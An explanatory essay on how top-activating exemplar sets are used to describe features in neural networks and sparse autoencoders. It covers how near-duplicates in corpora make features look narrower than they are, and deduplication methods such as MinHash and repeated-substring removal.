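# Redundancy and diversity in exemplar sets used to explain learned features

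## What does a set of top examples tell us about a learned feature?

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers as it turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. It usually studies *features*, which can be single neurons, channels in an image network, or learned directions in the space of a layer's neurons. Each feature gives one number for a given input, called its *activation*, which is at or near zero for most inputs and large for a few.

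Learned features come out of training without labels, so researchers commonly look at examples to find out what a feature is for. They run a large body of data through the network, pick out the inputs that activate the feature most strongly, and look for what those inputs have in common. An input or excerpt used this way is an *exemplar*, and the exemplars for one feature form its *exemplar set*. The method is simple and often works, but it depends heavily on which exemplars are in the set. Twenty near-copies of one web page are much weaker evidence than twenty different pages.

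### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are awkward to study because one neuron can activate on unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that activates on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in the paper's own small language model that activates on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call a feature *polysemantic* when the inputs that activate it fall into distinct kinds with no evident common meaning. Each kind is a *facet* of the feature. A feature can have several facets without being polysemantic if a single idea covers them all.

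The *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to find better units. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few active features out of many. If x is the list of neuron activations in a layer at some token (a word or a piece of a word), the SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

where each d is a fixed direction, each f(x) is the activation of the feature that goes with that direction, and b is a constant offset. Training penalises the gap between x and its reconstruction, and it also penalises the sum of the feature activations, so most of them settle at zero for any given token. In the run they studied most closely, Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. A human rater who did not know which was which found the features far easier to interpret than the neurons.

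That still leaves 4,096 features to explain, and large SAEs have hundreds of thousands, too many for people to read exemplars for all of them. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write the explanations, and their employer, OpenAI, released machine-written descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Much of the later work uses the same approach.

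### From corpus to description

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. The feature activates on the word "buffer", among other things.

Paulo and colleagues ran a corpus of 10 million tokens of web text through the model in stretches of 256 tokens and recorded every feature's activation at every token. For the buffer feature, almost all of the recorded values are zero, with an occasional positive number. The choice of corpus limits every later step, since exemplars can only come from text that is in it. On average, 15% of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE never activated on this sample, compared with only 1% on the Pile, a corpus closer to the SAE's own training data.

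The simplest way to choose which activating passages to show is *top-k selection*, which fills the exemplar set with the k inputs that activate the feature most strongly. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, measured each feature on 50,000 fragments of 64 tokens, kept the 20 with the highest activations, and showed five of those to GPT-4. Paulo and colleagues show 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, and for the buffer feature they report the results of using two different sets, one drawn from the top activations and one from the whole range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten top examples with five from each quarter of the feature's nonzero activations.

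The excerpts also need marks, because a 32-token passage does not by itself show which token activated the feature. Paulo and colleagues put double angle brackets around the active tokens, as in "a << buffer >> between the two armies", and list the activation strengths underneath. The threshold for counting a token as active is a judgement call. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) marks only tokens above 10% of the feature's highest activation in the corpus. For images, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) pairs each top image with an overlay of the patches where activation is high.

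The marked excerpts go to the *explainer*, the person or language model that writes the description. Here the explainer was Llama 3.1 70B, which was instructed to describe concisely what the examples have in common. Given the top exemplars of the buffer feature, it described "something that separates, shields, or protects one thing from another", with physical barriers, chemical reactions and data processing as settings. Given exemplars from across the whole range, it wrote a looser description that included zones and cushions as well as "buff", "buffs" and Buffy, the television character.

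### Grading the description

The last step is to test the description on passages that the explainer has not seen. A language model called the *scorer* uses the description to predict where the feature activates. Three versions of this test are widely used.

In *simulation*, the method of Bills and colleagues, the scorer predicts an activation for every token of every test passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations p and the true activations a:

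r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

where the sums run over all tokens and the bars denote averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the truth, and 0 means the description was no help. Simulation is expensive, since the scorer must work through each token. Paulo and colleagues put the cost for 100,000 features at about $3,600 for the cheapest variant with an open model, against roughly $600 to $700 for either of the alternatives.

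*Detection* tests a description on whole passages instead of individual tokens. The scorer sees a few shuffled passages, some of which activate the feature, and picks out those that fit the description. *Fuzzing* tests the description on individual tokens. The scorer sees passages with tokens already marked, some correctly on the tokens where the feature is active and some on the wrong tokens, and judges which passages are marked correctly. For the buffer feature, marking "buffer" in "a buffer between the two armies" would be correct, but marking "armies" would not.

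Detection and fuzzing scores can disagree in informative ways. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. Its description was about verbs that link a subject to additional information. When the verb was already marked, the scorer could see that it fit the description. Without marks, the scorer could not tell which passages the feature activates on, because so much English text contains such verbs.

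Papers report these judgements as accuracy or as *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen activating passage above a randomly chosen non-activating one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

The description of the buffer feature based on top exemplars had an accuracy of 0.74 on detection and 0.80 on fuzzing, compared with 0.93 and 0.95 for the looser description. Presumably the scorer rejected the passages about Buffy because the first description was about things that separate and protect. But the two exemplar sets differed in how strongly they activated the feature as well as in how varied they were, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

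The scores call for some caution. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) re-examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their descriptions. The wrongly marked passages tended to carry more marks than the rightly marked ones. A rule given the number of marks in the wrongly marked passages, but not the description, was right 96.9% of the time (averaged over the two kinds of passage), against 83.8% for the language models that did the original scoring. Chen's conclusion is about the level of the scores; the study does not show that they rank features in the wrong order. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of corpus, exemplars, explainer and wording together affected scores more than the design of the SAE did.

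### Too narrow and too broad

A description of a feature can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, illustrated both errors in a 2024 post with a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word *stop*" is too broad because it covers every case that activates the feature (high *recall*) but also many that do not (low *precision*). The description "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow because it covers only cases that activate the feature but misses those after "won't".

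Some feature descriptions are too broad. Neuronpedia described one feature as third-person singular verbs. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), texts written to fit that description failed to activate the feature, whose real trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. Sampling exemplars more widely does not by itself solve this problem. Paulo and colleagues report a feature that an explainer described clearly from the top exemplars, as being about food and leftovers. That description scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. When the exemplars came from the whole range of activations, the explainer gave a vague description about prepositions, articles and words of possession, which scored 0.54 and 0.57, barely above chance.

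A strict test would require a feature to activate on all and only the inputs that fit its description. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied that standard to GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. Ordinary grading is less strict and can miss descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. The non-activating passages are usually a random sample, and a random passage seldom contains the word "stop", so grading rarely reveals that the description "the word *stop*" is too broad. Grading also misses descriptions that are too narrow when the activating test passages come from the top of the activation range, as the exemplars did. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, graded on five highly activating fragments and five random ones. Paulo and colleagues avoided this problem by taking ten test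 passages from each tenth of the activation range, and they note that the weakness of descriptions from top exemplars would not have shown up otherwise.

### What the top of the range leaves out

Top-k selection shows only a small fraction of a feature's activations. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a thousand, which is more often than most SAE features. In a corpus of 10 million tokens, it activates 10,000 times, and its top 20 exemplars cover only the strongest 0.2% of those activations.

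A feature's top examples sometimes look quite different from the rest of its activations. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their training tokens. Arabic accounted for 98% of the tokens where the feature was strongly active, but 25% where it was barely active. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) shows a feature whose strongest activations all fall in computer code, while the weaker ones are scattered over diverse contexts. Bricken and colleagues note that many polysemantic neurons look as if they had one meaning "if you only look at top dataset examples".

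There is still a decent argument for starting with the top examples, because strong activations have larger effects on what the model does next and so matter most to get right. Bricken and colleagues argue this firmly for their one-layer model but only conjecture that it holds for larger ones. Weak activations may also be partly noise, a sign that the SAE has learned a direction slightly different from the one the model uses.

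Exemplars that all activate a feature strongly can still differ from one another or be nearly identical. A *near-duplicate* is an input that differs from another only in details irrelevant to the explanation, such as a date in a text or the crop of a photograph. *Redundancy* is the degree to which exemplars repeat information that others in the set already give, and *diversity* is the degree to which they differ while still activating the feature. Forty copies of one legal notice with forty different dates contain about as much evidence as a single copy. They are also hard to interpret because they share the same subject, wording, layout, and punctuation. An explainer asked to say what they have in common cannot tell which of those traits the feature depends on.

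A coherent set of top examples can arise in two ways. The feature may be narrow, and a DNA feature described by Bricken and colleagues is a good candidate. All ten of the strongly activating examples they drew at random were DNA, and when the feature's activity didn't match a simple test for strings of the letters A, T, C and G, it was nearly always because the test was too strict. Or the feature may only look narrow because the examples all come from one of its facets. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes such a neuron in the language model BERT. Its top sentences seemed to follow one pattern in a collection of Quora questions, another in a Wikipedia dataset and a third in a collection of books. Anyone who looked at only one dataset would have seen a coherent list and had no reason to check the others. According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis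 of Transformers* (2023), the neurons in that study showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

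## Why do the strongest examples repeat one another, and does deduplication fix it?

A trained network gives the same activation every time it processes the same text. Suppose a corpus holds 25 copies of a legal notice that activates a feature very strongly. All 25 copies get the same activation and rank together, so top-k selection with k = 20 may return only that notice. Random sampling is much less prone to this. If the feature activates 5,000 times in the corpus, a random draw of 20 activations has only about a one in ten chance of including a copy of the notice.

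Near-duplicates probably behave similarly, since changing a date often has little effect on the activation. Top-k selection can therefore turn modest repetition in the corpus into heavy repetition in the exemplar set. The obvious remedy is *deduplication*, finding copies and keeping only one of each, but how well it works depends on where the repetition came from.

### Where the repetition comes from

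The most obvious source of repetition is copied text. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) searched ten large corpora and found one notice about registering to log in 1.8 million times in OSCAR, a collection of web pages. Boilerplate also recurs on pages that otherwise differ. One of the most common ten-token sequences in C4, another web corpus, comes from the blog footer "You can follow any responses to this entry through".

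A single document can also supply several exemplars. A feature for contract language might activate at dozens of tokens in one contract. If each activation gets its own excerpt, with 18 tokens on either side, two excerpts centred five tokens apart share 32 of their 37 tokens. Taking one excerpt per document avoids this, but it requires knowing where each document begins. According to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), the training data of the Pythia language models consist of shuffled documents packed into sequences of 2,049 tokens with no marker between them. When the model processes a passage, it can also use text from the unrelated document before it, so two copies of a passage may get somewhat different activations.

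Some exemplar sets repeat a word because the feature detects that word. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, describe a feature whose most strongly activating token is consistently "forever", in varied contexts, and another that activates on "gu" at the start of words such as "guarana" and "Gucci". These exemplars are not redundant, because their varied contexts show that the feature depends on the word and not on a subject or a layout.

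In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary SAE training encourages features of this kind because the SAE has to reproduce everything about each token, including its wording and formatting. They sampled 1,000 features from a standard SAE and looked at ten strong contexts for each, all from different documents. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of the ten shared a concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. Only 17.2% passed, compared with 34.8% for an SAE trained on averages over whole passages. A feature with no clear pattern would also fail the test, so the other 82.8% need not all be word detectors.

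Photograph collections also contain repetition, because people take several pictures of the same thing. ImageNet-1k is a standard collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, with another 50,000 for validation. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that ImageNet's near-duplicates include crops and resized versions, as well as separate pictures from one scene or photo shoot. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) found that 34 of the 50 validation images in the "planetarium" class show the same building in Buenos Aires. A researcher who searched only those 50 images could easily mistake a feature that responds to domes for one specific to that planetarium.

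The last source is a small search pool. A Neuronpedia page for a feature of Gemma 2 2B gives the size of its pool as 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens, which comes to

36,864 × 128 = 4,718,592 tokens.

A feature active on one token in a thousand would activate about 4,700 times in this pool, which leaves plenty of examples to choose from. A feature active on one token in 50,000 would activate about 94 times, perhaps in only a handful of documents. Features that rare are common in large SAEs. Paulo and colleagues found that 30% of the features in their 131,000-feature SAE activated no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, or at most one token in 50,000. The figure fell to 15% when they searched the Pile instead. For such rare features, removing copies may shorten the exemplar set without making it much more varied.

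### How much repetition corpora contain

Elazar and colleagues counted exact copies by computing a short code from each document's text and looking for repeated codes. In the Pile, a curated collection of English text, 139 million of 211 million documents (66%) were identical to at least one other. Much of this duplication was deliberate, since the makers of the Pile included some sources several times to give them more weight. About half the documents in RedPajama and about half the captions in LAION-2B-en, a collection of captioned images, were also duplicates. C4 had no exact copies because its makers had already removed them.

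Near-duplicates are harder to count. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) searched four datasets for them using two methods. One found whole documents that nearly matched, and the other found passages of at least 50 tokens that appeared verbatim in more than one place.

| Dataset | Contents | Near-duplicate documents | Tokens in repeated passages |
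|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | web pages | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | news articles | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | single sentences from news | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B | English Wikipedia | 0.39% | 2.76% |

Copies also occur across corpora, which matters when searching a mixture of them. *Zyda* (2024), which describes a dataset assembled from several existing ones, identified roughly 90 million Pile documents with duplicates. Only 35% of those duplicates came from the Pile itself, and the rest came from other collections, such as the code corpus StarCoder.

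These percentages are a poor guide to how repetitive an exemplar set will be, because a search pool is usually a tiny sample of a corpus. Suppose a pool contains 36,864 documents drawn at random from the 360 million in C4, or about one in 10,000. Most of the near-duplicate groups that Lee and colleagues found in C4 were pairs, and the sample would almost never include both members of a pair. But the largest group had 250,933 members, and the sample would include about 25 of them, enough to fill a top-20 list. The Pile's 66% is less alarming than it sounds for the same reason, since its groups of identical documents have only about two members on average. Repetition in an exemplar set depends mostly on whether the corpus contains a few enormous groups and whether the feature happens to activate strongly on one of them.

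The figures for image datasets are similar. Kisel and colleagues found 5,836 ImageNet-1k training images that were pixel-for-pixel copies of others, less than half a percent of the total. *Déjà Vu* (2018), which used a looser test, put duplicates at 1% of ImageNet-1k but 10.4% of the larger ImageNet-22k. In the validation set, Kisel and colleagues found 29 identical pairs and 69 images in near-duplicate groups. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) had also reported that manual inspection turned up very few. Yet the same validation set contains the 34 pictures of one planetarium, so a feature that responds to a class like that can still have repetitive examples even when the average duplicate rate is low.

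### How deduplication works

**Exact matching** starts by *normalising* each text, for example by putting it in lower case and reducing every run of spaces and line breaks to one space. It then computes a *hash*, a short code that is the same for identical texts and almost certainly different for any others, and keeps one text per code. This takes little compute even for huge corpora, but it misses duplicates with very small differences. Lee and colleagues found a sentence in LM1B that occurs once with a comma after "1979" and once without, and normalising case and spacing would leave both versions in place.

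**MinHash.** A more tolerant approach is to measure how much two texts overlap. Break each text into its *n-grams*, the runs of n consecutive words or tokens, and call the two sets of n-grams A and B. The *Jaccard index* is the number of n-grams the texts share divided by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

With n = 2, the phrase "offer ends on 4 May" gives the pairs "offer ends", "ends on", "on 4" and "4 May", and "offer ends on 9 May" gives "offer ends", "ends on", "on 9" and "9 May". The phrases share two of the six distinct pairs, so J = 2/6 ≈ 0.33.

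It would take far too long to compute this for every pair of documents, as C4 alone has about 65 quadrillion pairs. *MinHash* is a shortcut. It turns every n-gram in a document into a number with a random-looking function and records the smallest. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard index, so repeating the procedure with many different functions gives a good estimate of the overlap. Lee and colleagues used 5-grams and 9,000 such numbers per document, which amounts to 450 groups of 20. Two documents become a candidate match if all 20 numbers agree in at least one group, which happens with probability

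P = 1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The probability rises steeply with J, from under 2% at J = 0.6 to 99.5% at J = 0.8. They then compared each candidate pair directly and counted the two documents as duplicates only if turning one into the other took edits totaling less than a fifth of the longer document's length.

Deduplication settings chosen for whole documents can miss near-duplicates among short excerpts. Changing one token in the middle of a 500-token document alters five of its 496 5-grams, so the Jaccard index between the two versions is still 0.98. A 32-token excerpt has only 28 5-grams, so after the same change the two versions share 23 of 33 distinct 5-grams. This gives J ≈ 0.70, for which the formula predicts only a 28% chance of a candidate match. Comparing excerpts would require shorter n-grams or a lower threshold.

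**Repeated-substring removal** deletes extra copies of long passages, such as cookie notices, that otherwise different pages share. To find these passages, Lee and colleagues joined a whole dataset into one long sequence, listed every ending of that sequence, and sorted the list alphabetically. For the word "banana" the sorted list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Endings that start with the same text end up next to each other, as "ana" and "anana" do here, so a program only has to compare neighbours. Whenever two neighbours began with the same 50 tokens, they removed the passage from one of the two places.

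The method finds little in LM1B because 90% of its sentences are shorter than 50 tokens. It would find nothing in a set of 32-token excerpts, so it has to run on the corpus before anyone cuts it into excerpts. Once they find a repeated passage, some researchers remove only that passage, while others also remove text around it, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024).

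**Embedding-based removal** can catch near-duplicates that comparing pixels tends to miss, such as two photographs of the same building from slightly different angles. A neural network turns each image or text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that tends to be close to the lists for similar inputs. A program then finds each item's nearest neighbours, links any two closer than a chosen threshold, and keeps one item from each linked group. *Déjà Vu* describes this procedure for ImageNet, with a deliberately strict threshold.

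The threshold is hard to choose because there is no natural point at which similar pictures become copies. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) used embeddings only to propose pairs, which people then checked by eye. It reported that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, had near-duplicates in the training set, compared with an earlier estimate of 8%.

### Three places to remove copies

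Researchers can deduplicate the model's training data, the SAE's training data, or the corpus they search for exemplars. Deduplicating either set of training data can change which features exist, while deduplicating the search corpus changes only which examples of a feature people see.

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) provide the best evidence that repetition in a model's training data affects its internal workings. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, they trained language models on data in which 90% of the tokens were unique and 10% came from a small subset repeated many times. When the subset was 0.1% of the data, repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did only about as well as a model half its size. Far fewer or far more repeats did little harm. They suspect that the damage peaks when the model can memorise the repeated text, but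 only by using much of its capacity.

Repeated training data also hurt copying more than general performance. In one test, models had to predict a paragraph of *Harry Potter* that appeared 11 times in a row. When only 3% of the training data was repeated, at the worst number of repeats, models did as badly on this test as models a third of their size, while their general performance matched that of models at most 15% smaller. The repeated data also weakened *induction heads*, components inside the model that continue a pattern by finding where it occurred earlier in the text. But Hernandez and colleagues studied attention heads, not features in the sense used here, and they did not look at whether features became narrower or harder to explain.

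The Pythia suite seems well suited to studying that question. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained models of eight sizes on the Pile and again on a copy with near-duplicates removed using MinHash at a threshold of 0.87. They found no clear benefit from deduplication on language benchmarks. However, the models trained on the deduplicated data still saw repeated text. Deduplication shrank the Pile to 207 billion tokens, and every model trained on about 300 billion, so these models went through the data about one and a half times.

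Later work on the suite also leaves the question open for features. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024) found that the weights of Pythia models changed in similar ways during training on raw and deduplicated data. However, its raw-data models had 14 and 31 million parameters, while its deduplicated ones had 70 million or more, so size and data varied together. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* left out the 2.8-billion-parameter model because its checkpoints might not match the recorded order of the data. Checking for such a mismatch would be a sensible first step in comparing features across the two halves of the suite.

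The closest evidence on SAE training data concerns diversity in general, not copies. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on equal numbers of activations, chosen either at random or by repeatedly picking the activation farthest from those already chosen, which would tend to pass over copies. The second method gave higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons but worse reconstruction of the model's activations. Some gains were small, such as from 0.704 to 0.718 in one setup for Gemma 2 2B. The method also favoured unusually large activations, with an average size up to 29% above normal for that model, so it is hard to say whether variety or size caused these differences.

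If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on raw text and another trained on deduplicated text had mostly different features, that would not by itself show that duplicates were responsible, because the difference could be due to chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. In one case with 131,000 features, only 30% were common to different runs.

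Deduplicating the search corpus takes much less compute and leaves the feature unchanged. But it can hide the fact that a feature detects one repeated passage. Lee and colleagues found a 61-word sentence about wedding designs that occurs 61,036 times in C4. Models trained on data like this memorise some of it. Over 1% of the tokens that their models produced without a prompt belonged to passages copied from the training data, and deduplicating that data cut the rate tenfold. A model trained on the original C4 could plausibly have a feature that detects the wedding sentence and little else. A researcher who searched the original corpus would see 20 copies of the sentence and might guess what the feature detects. After deduplication, the sentence would appear once, followed by 19 weaker and perhaps unrelated examples, and the feature would look polysemantic.

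The copies are redundant as exemplars, but their number is informative if the model trained on them. Keeping one copy and noting how many others there were would remove the redundancy without losing that information.

### Filtering the examples of one feature

A program can improve a feature's exemplar set without deduplicating the whole corpus, by retrieving the strongest examples and removing copies from that short list. Meng and colleagues did this when they prepared data to train SAEVerbalizer, a language model that describes SAE features from their directions. To get reliable training descriptions, they collected existing ones from Neuronpedia and had another language model check each against the feature's examples.

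For each feature, Meng and colleagues ranked the stored examples by highest activation and cut each to a window of up to 18 tokens on either side of the strongest token. They dropped any window that matched another, ignoring differences in case and spacing, and kept up to 12 of the rest. Comparing short windows can catch repetition that comparing whole documents would miss. If two long pages share only a footer and the feature activates in the middle of it, the two windows are identical and the filter drops one, even though the full pages differ. The filter was a routine step in preparing the data, and Meng and colleagues did not test how much it contributed.

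Before building the dataset, they inspected 200 randomly chosen features from one large SAE by hand and found that for 155 of them, the top examples were too mixed to show a coherent pattern. Excessive similarity is evidently not the usual problem in that SAE. It can still mislead people about the minority of features that do look coherent, and people are most likely to trust descriptions of those features.

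A filter that removes only identical snippets leaves a lot of repetition. Two overlapping windows from one document pass if their strongest tokens differ, because the windows start and end in different places. Snippets that share a template also pass. Lee and colleagues found web pages in C4 that advertise flights in the same words and differ only in details such as airports, countries and months. Elazar and colleagues found pages from a telephone directory site with a different number on each. Nearly 1% of the documents in the Pile are exactly 8,194 characters long, because they come from a set of generated mathematics problems cut to a fixed length. Snippets from one template need not be identical, but an explainer would learn little more from 12 of them than from two or three.

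MinHash with settings suited to short texts would catch many of the templates, but it would miss paraphrases, which can report the same event without sharing any five-word sequence. Embeddings can group paraphrases, but a similarity threshold loose enough to do so may also merge examples that differ in the detail that determines whether the feature activates. For example, "please stop" and "don't stop" have similar wording and probably similar embeddings, but the feature from the last section that activates on "stop" after "don't" would activate only on the second.

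Examples that share a topic are an even harder problem. Twelve original reports of different football matches are not copies by any of these tests. They are good evidence if the feature responds to football, but nearly as misleading as twelve copies of one report if it responds to narrow victories of any kind, including elections and court rulings. No deduplication threshold can distinguish these two cases. Doing so requires a method that looks for differences among the activating examples as well as rejecting copies.

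## How does repetition make a feature look narrower than it is?

An explainer infers a general rule from a few examples. Its guess depends on how many examples there seem to be and how alike they seem, and copies increase both.

Take an imaginary feature that activates on words that set a deadline, whether in a legal notice, a homework assignment or the rules of a competition. Suppose top-k selection with k = 10 returns these exemplars:

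| Copies | Notice | Excerpt, with the active words marked |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | class-action settlement | Class members must submit a claim form << by 4 May >> |
| 2 | estate of someone who has died | Creditors must present their claims << before 12 June >> |
| 1 | planning application | Objections must reach the council << by 30 September >> |

The copies of each notice differ only in their dates. An explainer would probably describe the feature as filing deadlines in legal notices, or perhaps even as class-action settlements. Ten exemplars seem to support that description, but they contain only three different texts.

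The explainer can go wrong by counting copies as independent evidence, by missing the feature's other facets, or by mistaking something the notices happen to share for what activates the feature. Removing the copies fixes the double counting but may do little about the other two errors.

### Counting copies as evidence

Psychologists who study how people learn words have a precise account of why similar examples suggest a narrow meaning. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, use a rule called the *size principle*, from a theory that Tenenbaum developed with several colleagues. Suppose someone draws n examples independently and at random from a concept h, which covers |h| things in total. If h covers all of the examples, the probability of drawing them is

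p(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

and otherwise it is 0. A small concept has fewer things to draw from, so each one is more likely to come up. This advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

Suppose legal notices make up a tenth of passages that set a deadline. Each independent example from a legal notice then favours "legal deadlines" over "deadlines" by a factor of 10. Ten such examples would favour the narrow concept by a factor of 10¹⁰, but three would favour it by only 10³. The seven extra copies in the worked set add no evidence, because near-duplicates rank together whichever concept is right.

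The result also depends on the explainer's prior odds, which Bayes' rule multiplies by the factor above. If the prior odds make "deadlines" 1,000 times as likely as "legal deadlines", three independent examples make the two equally likely. If the explainer wrongly counts the three texts as ten independent examples, it favours the narrow concept by ten million to one.

Even the factor of 1,000 is too high for top exemplars, because they are not a random sample. The feature might activate on every deadline but most strongly on formally worded ones. Top-k selection would then return only legal notices, so the exemplar set would be equally likely under both concepts and the factor would be 1. Deduplication corrects the number of examples but does not remove this selection bias.

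### What people and language models do with similar examples

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the size principle by teaching people invented words. In one experiment, 22 students saw photographs with a label such as "fep" and then picked out the other feps from 24 more photographs. After seeing one Dalmatian, they usually chose other breeds of dog too. After seeing three Dalmatians, they mostly chose only Dalmatians. Averaged over these trials and similar ones with vegetables and vehicles, they chose 76% of the available items from the same everyday category (such as dogs) after one example, but only 16% after three examples of one narrow kind. After three varied examples, such as three breeds of dog, they chose 91%. The extra Dalmatians did not rule out any meaning that the first had left open, so the students must have been responding to the coincidence that all three examples were Dalmatians.

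Another experiment, with 36 children aged three to five, comes closer to the problem of copies. The experimenter labelled one object three times for some children, and labelled three similar objects once each for others. The children extended the word to other members of the everyday category 40% of the time after seeing the single object and 6% of the time after seeing the three. Both groups heard the word three times, so the children seem to have counted objects rather than repetitions.

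That is encouraging, but the children could see that they were being shown the same object each time, because the experimenter put it down and picked it up again in front of them. Someone who reads seven notices with seven different dates has a much weaker clue that they are near-copies. Xu and Tenenbaum did not test disguised copies, so their results make it plausible that near-duplicates mislead people, but don't measure how much.

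In a related study, an experimenter labelled one object and then either labelled two more like it or asked the learner to find two more. Learners who had to find them chose similar objects, and afterwards they gave the word a broader meaning than learners who had watched the experimenter choose. This is sensible, because the similarity came from their own choices and so gave them little reason to think the word's meaning was narrow. Top exemplars are also similar partly because of how a program selects them, but an explainer may not take that into account.

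Psychologists disagree about why people narrow a meaning in this way. In 2011 Spencer, Perone and colleagues attributed the narrowing to attention, memory and visual comparison, and found that it reversed when the examples appeared one at a time. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, reproduced both the narrowing and the reversal in 12 experiments with 50 participants each. The narrowing was large, at 1.1 to 1.4 standard deviations, in all six experiments that began with single examples, whether or not the pictures appeared together. It vanished or reversed in the six that began with sets of three, probably because participants still had those sets in mind when they saw the single examples. Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reproduces the effect with a model that builds up a category step by step without comparing the probabilities of different meanings.

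The effect is therefore fairly solid, even if the size principle is the wrong explanation. But the explanation matters for exemplar sets. If seeing similar things side by side draws attention to the details they share, near-copies could narrow a description even when the reader knows they are copies.

Language models also seem prone to double counting, at least when they judge factual claims. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions from retrieved documents, reviews two earlier results. In one, paraphrases of the same point changed a model's answer more readily than an equal number of diverse documents did. In the other, word-for-word repetition from a single source influenced models as much as real agreement among several sources. However, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs that most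 of the models it tested were sensitive to some kinds of dependence between sources.

Warning the model about copies may create another problem, since *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) reports that an instruction can also make a model give less weight to evidence that is not a copy. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) relies less on the model's judgement, using MinHash to estimate how many separate sources a set of news reports draws on. A similar count could accompany each exemplar. But these results may not carry over, because deciding which claim to believe is a different task from describing what excerpts have in common.

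### Missing facets and misleading coincidences

An explainer that knows it has only three texts can still miss a facet, because the copies have taken up places that other texts could have filled. Suppose competition rules account for a fifth of the deadline feature's activations. Ten exemplars drawn independently at random would miss them with probability

(1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

while three would miss them with probability 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. Deduplication frees seven places in the worked set, which helps if competition rules come next in the ranking. If hundreds of other legal notices activate the feature more strongly, the new top ten will still contain nothing else.

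The three notices also share incidental traits, such as a formal tone and the word "must". Copies make other details look more common than they are. The phrase "class members" appears in seven of the ten exemplars but in only one of the three distinct texts. Real exemplar sets usually contain some noise, so an explainer could reasonably take whatever those seven share as the pattern and dismiss the other three as exceptions.

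Choosing the wrong property can make a description too broad as well as too narrow. "Legal notices" leaves out homework deadlines, but it also covers many legal sentences that contain no deadline and would not activate the feature. An explainer could rule out this description with one activating example from outside the law, or with a legal notice that doesn't activate the feature.

Language models make mistakes of this kind. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) asked GPT-4 to explain attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one token to another. They gave GPT-4 some prompts in which a head was active and some in which it was not. One group of heads was active when a phrase from earlier in the prompt was repeated, with a different phrase in each prompt. GPT-4 missed this pattern and either gave explanations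 that were too broad or pointed to the greater length of the active prompts, which was often a side effect of how the researchers had shortened them.

Neo and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 does better when the same words or meanings recur across several prompts. If so, a set of near-copies is especially risky, because its examples share many words that may have nothing to do with the feature.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

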